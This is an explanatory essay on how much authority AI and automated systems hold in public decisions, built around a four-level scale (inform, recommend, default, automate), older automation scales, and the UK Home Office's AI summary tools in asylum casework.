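# How much authority AI systems hold in public decisions: inform, recommend, default and automate

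## What it means for a system to hold authority over a public decision

Public bodies in many countries use computer systems when they grant benefits, set fines, sort visa applications and choose whom to investigate. Some of these systems apply fixed rules, some calculate statistical scores, and some are language models, which read and write text. How much authority a system holds depends on what the office does with its output, and very little on the technique behind it. In one office, an official reads the output and weighs it against the rest of the file. In another, the output goes straight into a letter refusing a claim, and no official opens the file unless the claimant complains.

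An AI system can have four levels of authority over a public decision. It can inform an official, recommend an outcome, set a default that takes effect unless someone stops it, or automate the decision and leave people to appeal afterwards. These names are a working vocabulary condensed from older scales in engineering and public administration, and they don't come from any single author or standard.

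A program "holds" authority only in a loose sense. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat automation as delegation, in which a person who can answer for a decision hands part of it to a machine. They doubt that "fully automated" has a clear meaning, since some responsible person always controls the automation. They add that partial automation, such as risk scores in criminal justice, can deserve more attention than full automation, such as machine translation of company news. The level of authority therefore measures how much of a decision the output settles, not how much the decision matters.

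### The decision and the steps before it

An administrative decision is a public body's binding decision on the rights, duties or benefits of a particular person or firm. Examples include granting unemployment benefit, refusing a building permit and denying parole. German lawyers call such a decision a *Verwaltungsakt*, while American lawyers call it an adjudication or an order. Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, separates administrative decisions from policy, internal management and the delivery of services. For example, a warden who bars a disruptive young man from a welfare centre makes a service decision, while a social worker who rules on a family's benefits makes an administrative one. Auditors in Sweden counted 137 million automated or partly automated decisions at 13 agencies in 2019.

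Røhl describes a decision as the end product of a process and generally does not count the steps leading up to it as decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* starts from a wider definition that includes any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Choosing a household for a fraud inspection, for example, does not itself change anyone's benefit, so it is only a step under Røhl's definition, but it is arguably a decision under the Canadian one.

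Either way, systems are used in individual steps of a decision. Røhl borrows three phases from the organisation theorist Herbert Simon (gathering the facts, working out the possible outcomes, choosing one) and expects the choice to be the hardest to automate. Real offices divide the work more finely. The example used throughout is an invented city office that handles 10,000 claims for rent support a month, in five steps.

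1. Intake: the office receives the claim and makes sure that it is complete.
2. Checking records: the office compares the claim with tax, tenancy and population registers.
3. Eligibility: the office settles whether the household qualifies.
4. Amount: the office works out the monthly payment.
5. Notice: the office sends the tenant the decision and the reasons for it.

The steps leave officials different amounts of discretion, which is the legal room to weigh the circumstances of a case. Calculating the amount of help is arithmetic. Deciding eligibility mostly means comparing income with a limit, but suppose the city's rules also let the office help a household above the limit in "exceptional hardship". No register records such hardship, so someone has to judge it. Røhl also ties discretion to complexity. A speeding fine depends on one measured speed and one limit, while a permit for industrial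 emissions depends on many facts and several legal considerations. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023), a later article under another spelling of his name, concludes that a public body may not leave a decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines if the rules oblige the body to consider individual circumstances. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion.

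### Two questions that sort the levels

Does the output take effect without a human act? If it does, can someone stop it before it takes effect?

A system informs or recommends when its output has no effect until an official acts. A system that informs selects or presents information, such as "pay in March was three times the usual figure", and the official forms the judgement. A system that recommends names an outcome, such as "refuse". A system sets a default when its output takes effect unless an official or the affected person stops it first. A system automates when its output takes effect at once and a person looks at it only if someone challenges it.

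Suppose the result of the eligibility step automatically determines the amount and the notice. A tenant received a one-off severance payment in March. The tax register lists it as ordinary pay, which puts her income above the limit even though she qualifies.

| Level | What happens to her claim | Who can stop the refusal before it takes effect | Who bears the cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
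| Inform | The screen shows her income by month; an official judges the claim | The official, by reading the figures correctly | The official loses some time if she notices; the tenant loses her support if she does not |
| Recommend | The screen shows "refuse"; the claim waits until an official confirms or changes it | The official, by declining to confirm | The same people, but the official now has to disagree with a stated answer |
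| Default | The system schedules a refusal for the end of the month | An official who withdraws it, or the tenant if she objects in time | The tenant, unless somebody notices before the date |
| Automate | The refusal binds her immediately | Nobody | The tenant, at least until she wins an appeal |

A rough way to tell the levels apart is to imagine that every official is absent for a month. If the system only informs or recommends, 10,000 claims pile up undecided, which harms every tenant waiting for money. If it sets a default, each outcome takes effect on its date unless the tenant objects. If the step is automated, decisions continue as usual, but unanswered appeals pile up.

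The table follows an error that hurts the tenant. Errors in her favour work differently, most of all at the last level. A household that the system wrongly accepts has no reason to appeal, so appeal-only review (review that happens only after the decision has taken effect, and only if the affected person asks for it) will not find the mistake, and the city pays for it. If the city discovers the error two years later and demands the money back, the household has an unexpected debt.

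### Where default ends and automate begins

The top two levels, default and automate, differ in whether a decision can be challenged before it takes effect or only afterwards. If the office writes to a tenant on 1 June that her support will end on 30 June unless she objects by then, the decision is a default. If it instead writes on 1 June that her support has ended and that she may appeal until 30 June, the decision is automated, even though she has the same thirty days to respond and may well fill in the same form.

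Legal labels do not always match this distinction. Some rules suspend a decision until the time for appeal has run out. On this scale, such an "appeal" counts as an objection because the decision has not yet taken effect. If the decision binds at once and an appeal only pauses it from then on, the step is automated. People must also have a real chance to use their right to object. If a letter reaches the tenant on 2 July, after the 30 June deadline for objecting, the tenant can at best appeal.

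The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue with its own four levels of autonomy, draws the line differently. It places automated credit decisions among the systems that people supervise, so long as a person can override the outcome afterwards. That is reasonable if the concern is whether anyone can correct the machine at all. The stricter line seems better for public decisions, because a decision can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. For example, a tenant who wins her appeal in September has still had to find the rent for July and August.

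In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) compares a superior who must approve a project in advance with one who lets a subordinate start and can only halt the work later, at a cost *c*. The second superior steps in only when the better alternative is worth more than *c*. Later review therefore changes which errors survive. If an appeal costs the tenant €120 in lost pay and paperwork, a mistake worth €40 in total will probably stand, whereas an official checking the claim beforehand could have fixed it with a few keystrokes. The tenant is also worse placed than the superior in the model, who pays *c* herself, because much of the cost of an appeal falls on the person the error has already hurt.

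### Formal and effective authority

So far, the levels describe formal authority, which is the decision-making power that law or procedure assigns. Effective authority is how far the system's output determines the outcome in practice. At the recommend level, the official holds all the formal authority, but the system may have gained most of the effective authority without any change in the rules.

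The distinction comes from Aghion and Tirole, who speak of formal and "real" authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for the best of several projects. By spending effort, the superior learns with probability *E* which project is best for her. The subordinate finds his own favourite with probability *e*. Her best project is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth on average a share *α* of that. When she is informed, she picks her own project. When she is not, she accepts his proposal, and she is right to, since a blind choice of her own could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

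*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort, which climbs ever more steeply. The subordinate has real authority in the cases where he is informed and she is not, a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of the total. She could have overruled him in every one of them.

The rent-support office has five officials who each work 150 hours a month, which gives them four and a half minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. If a proper eligibility check takes half an hour, they can check 1,500 claims, and only if they do nothing else. The system proposes an outcome for every claim. The officials have formal authority over all of them, but the system's output settles at least 8,500. Aghion and Tirole call this overload. They also list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, such as urgency, which leaves the superior no time for a thorough look.

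Overload is the familiar story. A less obvious one follows from the formula. The superior raises her effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain from it, which gives

*g*′(*E*) = (1 − *e·α*)·*B*.

The right-hand side shrinks as the proposals improve. If *e·α* rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the gain from an informed check falls from a tenth of *B* to a hundredth. A sensible official will therefore check a very good system very little, and the system's effective authority will grow as a result. An official who almost never departs from the proposals may be careless, or she may be using her time where it does the most good.

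The model of managers and employees applies only partly to software. The subordinate in the model has career hopes and perks, and a program has neither, although its developers may have built it to serve a goal that the office does not share. The part about information applies well, because whoever lacks the time or knowledge to form a view ends up endorsing someone else's. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. In their model, an organisation that wants the person to keep making an effort is more likely to leave the decision with that person, and it invests less in the AI's reliability. This is a theoretical result, not evidence about actual offices, but it suggests that a city that improves an AI system's proposals cannot assume that staff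 will check them as carefully as before.

Loi and Spielkamp describe the same gap from the employee's side, using the example of a human-resources officer who rates job applicants with software. She is poorly trained, does not know which posts the ratings are unreliable for, and works under time pressure, while her managers encourage her to use the tool for everything. When asked for her reasons, she gives them honestly, but they are not good enough because she does not understand what she relied on. Although she formally makes the decision, much of the responsibility lies with the people who set her targets and training, and who never see an applicant's file.

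If officials rely so heavily on suggestions that they no longer assess claims individually, Røhl would class the practice as automated decisions, whatever the designers intended. This describes what people actually do, but it gives one label to two situations that call for different remedies. An office where officials may overrule the system but never do can hire staff or slow down, while an office where nobody may intervene needs a new procedure. It is more useful to name the level by formal authority and report effective authority next to it.

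### Why a level belongs to a step

The rent-support office might use a single piece of software for several steps. The software would automate intake by rejecting incomplete forms without anyone looking, inform at the record check by displaying register entries, and recommend an outcome on eligibility. It would then automate the calculation of the amount and set a default for notices, sending them on Friday evening unless an official holds them back. No single level describes the whole system well, and an average would hide the most important information, which is where an official's judgement can still change the result.

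Looking only at the last step would be just as misleading. Røhl notes that many legal duties, such as the duty to give reasons, apply to the final decision. A city can therefore point to an official's signature on every notice and truthfully say that a person made each decision, even if the outcome was fixed two steps earlier.

An official who signs a notice decides only the parts of it that she may change. If she can change the eligibility result, the system's output has no effect until she signs, so it is a recommendation. If she may correct only the address and the spelling, the system has automated the eligibility decision, even though she signs the notice.

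## The older scales behind the four levels

Engineers have graded automation for decades to help design control rooms, cockpits and remotely steered vehicles. Scholars of public administration later drew up scales to study what happens to an official's discretion when software takes over part of the work. The engineers made finer distinctions and ran experiments, while the administration scholars paid more attention to the law and to the people who write the rules. Each tradition separates things that the four levels merge, and some of those differences matter a good deal to a tenant whose claim fails.

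### Ten levels from undersea engineering

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles equipped with mechanical arms and sensors. An operator might move the arm herself, choose from movements a computer proposes, or let the computer work alone and report back.

Later authors reworded the list. The version below follows the automation chapter of a 2003 design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The wording in that standard came from publications from the 1990s. The levels are numbered from least to most automation.

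| Level | What the computer does | Nearest of the four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | None; the official works alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Inform |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Inform, if the official may go outside the list |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Recommend |
| 5 | Carries out an action if the user approves it | Recommend |
| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto an action, then carries it out | Default |
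| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | Automate |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | Automate |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if its program finds that necessary | Automate |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Automate |

Where level 3 belongs among the four levels depends on whether the official can choose an outcome the software left out. Suppose the screen in the rent-support office offers "refuse" and "ask for more documents" for a claim, but leaves out "grant for exceptional hardship". If the official can type in the missing outcome, the software only informs her, although it makes her less likely to think of that outcome. If she cannot, the software automates part of what otherwise looks like a human choice, because it rules out a hardship grant before she decides.

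Levels 4 and 5 both count as recommending, but they require different work from the official. At level 4 she writes the refusal herself, so agreeing with the software takes about as long as disagreeing. At level 5 she can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to start her own calculation. Her formal authority is the same at both levels, but the software's effective authority is probably greater at level 5.

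Level 6, which allows a limited time for a veto, corresponds only roughly to the default level. A person watching a robot arm may need just a few seconds to stop it. An official who receives 400 scheduled refusals at nine o'clock, with the letters leaving at five, has 72 seconds for each if she does nothing else all day. This procedure is formally a default but is close to automation in practice. The ten levels also give the veto to the operator alone, because undersea work involves only an operator and a computer. A public decision also involves the person it concerns, who may be able to stop it too.

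The four-level scale merges levels 7 to 10 of the older scale because the outcome binds at once in all of them. Those levels differ in how much the operator learns afterwards. The difference would matter more if it concerned what the tenant learns. An office could send its managers a full report every evening, which is level 7, and still never tell a tenant that the software has moved their claim to a slower queue. Appeal-only review cannot begin until the affected person knows there is something to appeal.

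Over time, designers began to use the list as a guide to what they should build. The FAA standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is the recommend level on the four-level scale. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. In a talk summarised by the National Academies, the engineer Mary Cummings cautioned against focusing on the specific numbers.

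### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number cannot describe a machine that gathers all the data by itself and then leaves the choice entirely to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four functions and let each function have its own level, from low to high:

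- *Acquiring information* means collecting and registering data.
- *Analysing information* means arranging the data so that a person can interpret them, for example by marking a value above a limit. It stops short of recommending anything.
- *Choosing* means selecting among possible decisions. This ranges from narrowing the options to picking one that will take effect unless a person intervenes.
- *Acting* means carrying the decision out.

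The functions resemble the three phases Røhl borrowed from Herbert Simon, plus execution at the end. The rent-support office might fill in the grid as follows.

| Function | What the software does with a claim | Level within the function | What the official can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Fetches tax, tenancy and population records overnight | High | Ask the tenant or her employer for other evidence |
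| Analyse | Adds up income by month and marks claims above the limit | Middle | Add up the figures again herself |
| Choose | Proposes "refuse" and waits | Middle | Confirm the proposal or replace it |
| Act | Writes the letter and sends it on Friday evening unless someone holds it back | Fairly high | Hold the letter back until then |

The error with the tenant's severance payment occurs when the software acquires the data and mislabels the payment. The analysis that follows is correct, since the sum really is above the limit, but the result in the third row is a mistaken proposal to refuse. The official has full authority over the proposal, but nothing on her screen gives her reason to doubt it. If the software had instead added March twice, she could have found the mistake from the monthly figures in front of her. The four levels treat both as errors in informing an official. The grid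 separates them, which helps because they need different remedies. An official can catch a faulty sum by checking it again, but needs outside evidence to catch a missing or mislabelled record.

The grid's extra detail makes it harder to rank systems. Write the levels of two systems as four numbers on the ten-point scale, in the order acquire, analyse, choose, act:

*A* = (9, 8, 2, 1) and *B* = (3, 2, 5, 6).

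*A* is more automated than *B* if it is at least as high in every function and higher in at least one. Here *A* is higher in the first two functions and lower in the last two, so neither system ranks above the other. Averaging the levels would give *A* more authority than *B* (5 against 4), even though *A* lists the options and leaves both the choice and its execution to an official, while *B* waits for her approval and then sends the letters unless somebody stops them. A single ranking requires deciding how much each function counts. Researchers who compare experiments commonly treat automation of a later function as a higher degree of automation. This is sensible for questions of authority, because an output comes closest to binding someone when the system chooses or acts.

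### Scales from public administration

Bovens and Zouridis proposed the most influential scale for government in 2002, after studying large Dutch agencies that make decisions in bulk, such as those that award student grants and fine motorists. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with people directly and have wide discretion. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, they work through each case on a computer that structures the questions and much of the answer. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

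This scale describes a whole agency, so it cannot show which step of a decision a person still controls. Its middle category also covers everything from a screen of register entries to a ready-made refusal. But it shows better than the four levels where the discretion goes. Somebody at the rent-support office has to write a rule for which payments count as income. A developer who forgets about severance pay has in effect refused every tenant in that position, including those who will not apply until next year. The four levels show that the software's output binds the tenant, but not that the developer determined that output.

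Røhl objected that most studies distinguished only between no automation, some support and full automation, and that they often described what a technology was designed to do instead of what officials did with it. To describe the range between the extremes more precisely, he searched for existing scales and case studies and built six types from them. These are ideal types in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, deliberately clear-cut constructions that no real office is likely to match exactly.

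| Røhl's type | What the software does | Nearest of the four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal automation | Little more than word processing | None |
| Acquisition and presentation of data | Collects and shows data about the case | Inform |
| Suggested procedural steps | Also suggests what the official should do next | Recommend for the procedure, inform for the outcome |
| Supported decisions | Also suggests one decision or a narrow range | Recommend |
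| Automated decisions | Decides through fixed, explicit relations between input and output | Automate |
| Autonomous decisions | Decides through learned relations that are implicit and keep changing | Automate |

The third type has no counterpart among the four levels. Røhl illustrates it with DUBU, a Danish system for child protection. DUBU shows social workers selected data and leads them through the required steps of an assessment, but they choose what help the child gets. He contrasts it with American disability benefits, where software picks out claims that look easy to grant and an official reviews the suggestion. The distinction is worth keeping because software that proposes "ask the employer for a payslip" does not assess the tenant's eligibility, but it may determine whether anyone discovers the severance payment. Describing each step separately partly solves this, as the office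 can then write "recommend" next to the gathering of evidence, provided it remembers to count that as a step.

In practice, offices mix the types. Røhl cites a study of Swedish driving licence permits by Andersson and colleagues (2018), in which staff handled 5 percent of cases manually and 41 percent with partial automation, and the system handled the other 54 percent alone. Five of the ten case studies that Røhl sorted showed some full automation, but forms of support for officials were more common. Yet of the 137 million automated decisions that the Swedish auditors counted, 121 million were fully automated. Both findings can be true because the simple decisions that a machine can make alone also tend to be the ones that agencies make by the million.

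A more awkward point for the four-level scale is that Røhl left out systems that act unless a person vetoes them in time. He knew of them from the engineering literature but could find no example in administrative decision-making. That is a reason for caution about the default level, but a weaker one than it seems, because he was looking for an official with a veto, not for outcomes that the affected person can stop by objecting.

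His last two types make a distinction that the four levels deliberately omit. In both, the software decides alone, but they differ in whether people can state how its inputs relate to its outputs. Røhl counts a system as automated even if developers used machine learning to find a pattern, provided they then examined it, wrote it down as an explicit rule and fixed it in place, so the distinction is not between old and new techniques. A model that keeps changing while in use counts as autonomous, and he notes that it is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons. For example, if a tenant challenges a refusal from March and an official takes up the case in June, the official needs to know what the model did in March. She can run the claim again if the rule is fixed, but if the model has since changed, she may be reviewing a different system from the one that refused the claim.

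### Objections to a single line

All these scales except the grid place systems on one line from human to machine, which suggests that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and uses separate axes for computer automation and human control. A surgical robot can be high on both, because it makes finer cuts possible while the surgeon directs them. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since nobody could react in time. Playing the piano is low on automation and high on control, and a mousetrap is low on both. For difficult tasks in changing circumstances, Shneiderman wants designers to aim high on both axes.

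The rent-support office could have its software do more of the work while giving the official more control over the outcome. When she corrects one entry so that a severance payment no longer counts as regular income, the software could immediately recalculate the claim, find eleven other claims with the same kind of payment, and let her choose whether to treat them the same way.

This is a good argument against using the four levels to measure how advanced a system is, but a weaker one against using them to describe authority. A particular refusal either needs an official to act before it takes effect or does not, however much computing went into it. In the improved office, the software still only recommends. Shneiderman supports the framework with examples and reasoning but does not compare offices or cockpits built in the two ways, so it remains unclear how often designers can fully achieve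 both high automation and high human control.

Shneiderman's framework also exposes a gap in the ten levels, which allow for a person vetoing the machine but not the reverse. Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and points to devices that overrule people for good reason. Railway systems keep drivers from taking curves too fast, and ignition locks stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. Public offices have many similar controls. A payment screen may reject any amount above the legal maximum, whatever the official types. That rejection is an automated step, even if the software only recommends everywhere else. It is easy to overlook because few people think of an error message as a decision. If the maximum in the software is out of date, the official may know the right amount and have no way to pay it.

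Johnson and colleagues go further in *Coactive Design* (2014) and question whether designers should divide the work this way at all. They argue that people and machines depend on each other in a shared task, so designers should ask whether each can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. Shneiderman dislikes this language of partnership and insists that computers are tools, but his practical advice overlaps with theirs.

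At the recommend level, an official can reject a wrongly proposed refusal only if the software gives her something to judge it by. Suppose one office's software shows an applicant's income month by month and another's shows only the yearly total. Both systems are at the recommend level because officials in both offices may reject any proposal. But the official in the second office cannot see that the applicant's income was unusual in March, so she has little basis for using her power. The level is defined by whose act is necessary, and finding out whether that act can be an informed one requires checking what the official sees on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues, who helped develop the older levels, also wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

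Rystrøm and colleagues (2026) object that a label for a system's role hides technical differences that matter. For example, two systems may both recommend refusals, but one applies a table of rules and the other is a language model that reads the tenants' letters. The table treats every severance payment in the same wrong way, so a single successful complaint can reveal the whole group of errors. The language model may read two nearly identical letters differently, so the office learns little about the next letter from correcting one, and it needs larger samples and repeated tests to check the system. An office that records only the level knows who has to approve a refusal, but not how to test the proposals.

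### Whether a level predicts what people do

Engineers hoped to use their scales to predict how well people would work, how much they would notice and how they would cope when the machine failed. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested several levels between manual and automatic control on a simulated task. Participants performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions, as long as the automation worked, but this arrangement made it harder for them to recover when it failed.

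Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this sort in a meta-analysis. They put the conditions of each experiment in order by degree of automation, which rises with a later function or with a higher level inside a function. They then compared that order with the order of the results. The results covered performance in routine operation, performance after a return to manual work, workload, and situation awareness, which means how well people grasp what is going on. The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation, which in the version that allows for ties is

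*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)).

*N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* is the number that both rankings put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers tied in each ranking. Suppose an experiment compares three levels, and people do significantly better at the highest but not significantly differently at the other two. Of the three pairs, two agree and one is tied in the results, so *τ* = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. A value of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means complete reversal and 0 means no relation. Since only the order counts, a slight but significant improvement scores the same as a large one.

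More automation went together with better routine performance and, less clearly, a lighter workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance once the automation had failed. The losses were most likely where the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which is close to the border between inform and recommend. If the pattern holds in public offices, a city gives up more than the rules suggest when its system moves from showing figures to proposing an outcome, since the official keeps all her formal authority. The best-known mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it.

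Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds in real workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they note that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students. In those four, the correlations between automation and routine performance were −0.816 for military personnel working outside their own specialty, 0 for other military personnel on a futuristic task, 0 for air traffic controllers and 1 for airline pilots. The controllers also scored 0 on every other measure. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Automation had no measurable relation to performance or workload, and situation awareness improved with it, the opposite of what the model predicts.

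These numbers undermine any simple law, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The method treats two conditions as tied unless the difference is statistically significant, and an experiment with few participants can easily miss a real difference. The zeros may therefore mean either that automation had no effect on the experts or that the studies were too small to show one. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method, though they use it for their comparison, and they accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple work.

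Their other evidence comes from people who tried to use the scales. An American working group on flight automation reported in 2013 that several airlines had based policies on fixed levels and later abandoned them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations did not fall into a single order from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

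David Kaber, who defends the models and whose position paper started the exchange, agrees that the experimental results are inconsistent. He wants more detailed models but would keep the existing ones until something better replaces them, because designers find them useful. He cites the car industry's adoption of levels of driving automation as a sign of the models' value. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the driving scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a theory that predicts badly. Wickens (2017), one of the three who devised the grid, defends it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

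Neither side was arguing about benefit offices, and it would be rash to assume that the students' losses or the nuclear operators' gains would carry over to them. A nuclear operator watches a process that keeps running while she thinks, and a failure usually has noticeable effects. The official in the rent-support office can put a claim aside until tomorrow, but a wrong refusal looks exactly like a correct one. The statement that "no refusal takes effect until an official confirms it" describes the office's procedure, and anyone can check it without a theory of human performance. To find out how many wrong refusals the official then confirms, the office has to count them.

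## Inform: systems that select and present information

An informing system leaves the judgement to the official, but she can weigh only the facts she is given, and software now does much of the selecting. It fetches records, shortens documents, scores claims and flags those that need a closer look. Each of these jobs leaves something out, usually for good reason, since nobody could read everything. Officials rarely notice an omission, because the screen looks the same whether a fact was left out or never existed.

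### Fetching and matching records

The rent-support office's record-check software leaves out anything that no register holds, such as an illness that used up the tenant's savings, and any record it fails to match. If the tenancy register spells her street differently from the claim form, the search returns "no tenancy found", the same result as for someone who rents nothing, and the official refuses the claim in good faith. A false match can add a stranger's wages to the file, but that error is easier to catch because the official can ask the tenant about an odd entry.

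A register or file also contains only what somebody recorded, so software that reads an interview transcript, for example, cannot recover an answer the applicant never gave. John Tuckett, the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined how the Home Office, the interior ministry, handles asylum claims. His report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), describes caseworkers who asked applicants to keep their answers short and failed to explore important facts. More than 80 percent of the caseworkers he surveyed thought the two hours allotted to an interview were too short, although the Home Office replied that interviews could run to three.

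Systems sometimes rightly leave information out on purpose. Until 2014, the Dutch population register gave the office that pays childcare benefit the second nationality of Dutch citizens. Since then it has passed on only their Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated how the office used applicants' nationality. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found that the office did not need the second nationality and broke the law by processing it.

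### Summaries that stand in for the file

A search either returns a document or misses it, but a language model that summarises a document replaces it with a new text. An official who reads only the summary decides from that text instead of the file. Suppose the tenant explains in the last paragraph of a two-page letter that her March payment was severance, and the model summarises the letter as "The tenant describes financial difficulties after losing her job." The summary is accurate, but it omits the fact that would have saved her claim.

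The official can still open the letter. Say that the summary drops a decisive fact in a share *s* of claims, that officials read the original in a share *r*, and that reading it takes *t* minutes. If the summary saves time only by replacing the original, then

time saved per claim = (1 − *r*)·*t*, and claims decided without the fact = *s*·(1 − *r*).

The time saved and the number of decisive facts missed both grow with 1 − *r*, the share of letters that officials don't read. Suppose that *s* = 5 percent of summaries omit a decisive fact and that skipping a letter saves *t* = 10 minutes. Officials who read 90 percent of the letters save one minute per claim on average and miss a decisive fact in 50 of the 10,000 monthly claims. If they read 50 percent, they save five minutes per claim and miss a decisive fact in 250. A summary can also save time harmlessly by helping officials navigate a letter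 they still read. An office that reports only the minutes saved cannot tell whether they came from faster reading or from skipped letters.

The Home Office tested two such tools in 2024. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to more than 50 pages. The other is a chat-style tool that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had a tool with those who did not.

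| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes of transcript review (32 percent) | 37 minutes of research |
| Users' confidence | 23 percent not fully confident in the summaries | 79 percent confident that answers reflected the notes, 5 percent not |
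| Users who would continue | 65 percent | 54 percent |

Each pilot ran in two units, which the ministry chose because they were available, and the caseworkers logged their own times. Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases proceeded as usual. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check and could not show how caseworkers would handle faulty ones.

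Reviewers found similar shares of sound decisions in both groups. That is weak reassurance. In Tuckett's figures, 51 percent of the asylum decisions that assessors sampled in the year to March 2025 were satisfactory. With a rate near one half, the margin of error on the difference between 334 and 95 cases is

1.96·√(0.51·0.49·(1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.11.

The reviewers assessed only a sample of the logged cases. Even if they had assessed every case, the tool could have lowered the share of sound decisions by ten percentage points without the drop being distinguishable from chance. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions, but it is hard for people to notice the influence of something they did not see.

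In a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, ministers maintain that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, finds this hard to reconcile with the time saved. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so he argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. The figures don't show whether caseworkers still read the full transcript. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 percent, implies that the review took roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, and 49 minutes is enough to read 50 pages at about a page a minute. Users also described the summary as a refresher, which suggests that some of them skipped a second reading rather than the first.

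### What happened after the pilots

The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers the policy search tool in July 2025 and the interview summary tool in April 2026. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the campaign group Open Rights Group based on parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised doubts, and 30 of them failed, which is 15 percent of the original 203.

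The group compares these rates with the pilot's 9 percent and concludes that errors have become more common, which may be right. If the specialists picked the 203 at random, the true rate behind the 15 percent is probably between 10 and 20 percent. But the pilot withdrew inaccurate or incomplete summaries, while the later checks used a scoring form, so the change in method may explain some of the difference. Results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, may also not apply to newer models.

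The group also objects that the ministry checked only about 0.3 percent of the summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* traces that figure to an estimated 70,000 cases over the period. The small share hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate, which depends on the number of summaries checked. But it matters a great deal to applicants, because in the pilot a specialist stopped bad summaries before anyone used them, and after the rollout at most three applicants in a thousand had that protection. If the estimate of 70,000 cases and the 15 percent error rate both hold, caseworkers received about 10,000 faulty summaries in four months.

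Omissions are harder to count than false statements. Illingworth reports that one of the five criteria on the specialists' form is whether a summary left out the most important facts. A summary fails only if it scores badly for factual consistency or the specialist finds it useless for getting oriented in the case. A specialist might well call a summary useless if it left out an applicant's arrest, but the form doesn't require that, so a fluent, accurate summary with one fact missing could pass.

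The search tool has had less scrutiny. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability varied, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that the ministry had stopped testing it. He also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. In his survey of July 2025, 15 percent of caseworkers had used AI tools other than the two approved ones. An office can therefore end up with an informing system that nobody decided to introduce. In the same survey, 84 percent believed that senior managers put the quantity of work first, and under that pressure people are likely to read a smaller share of the original documents.

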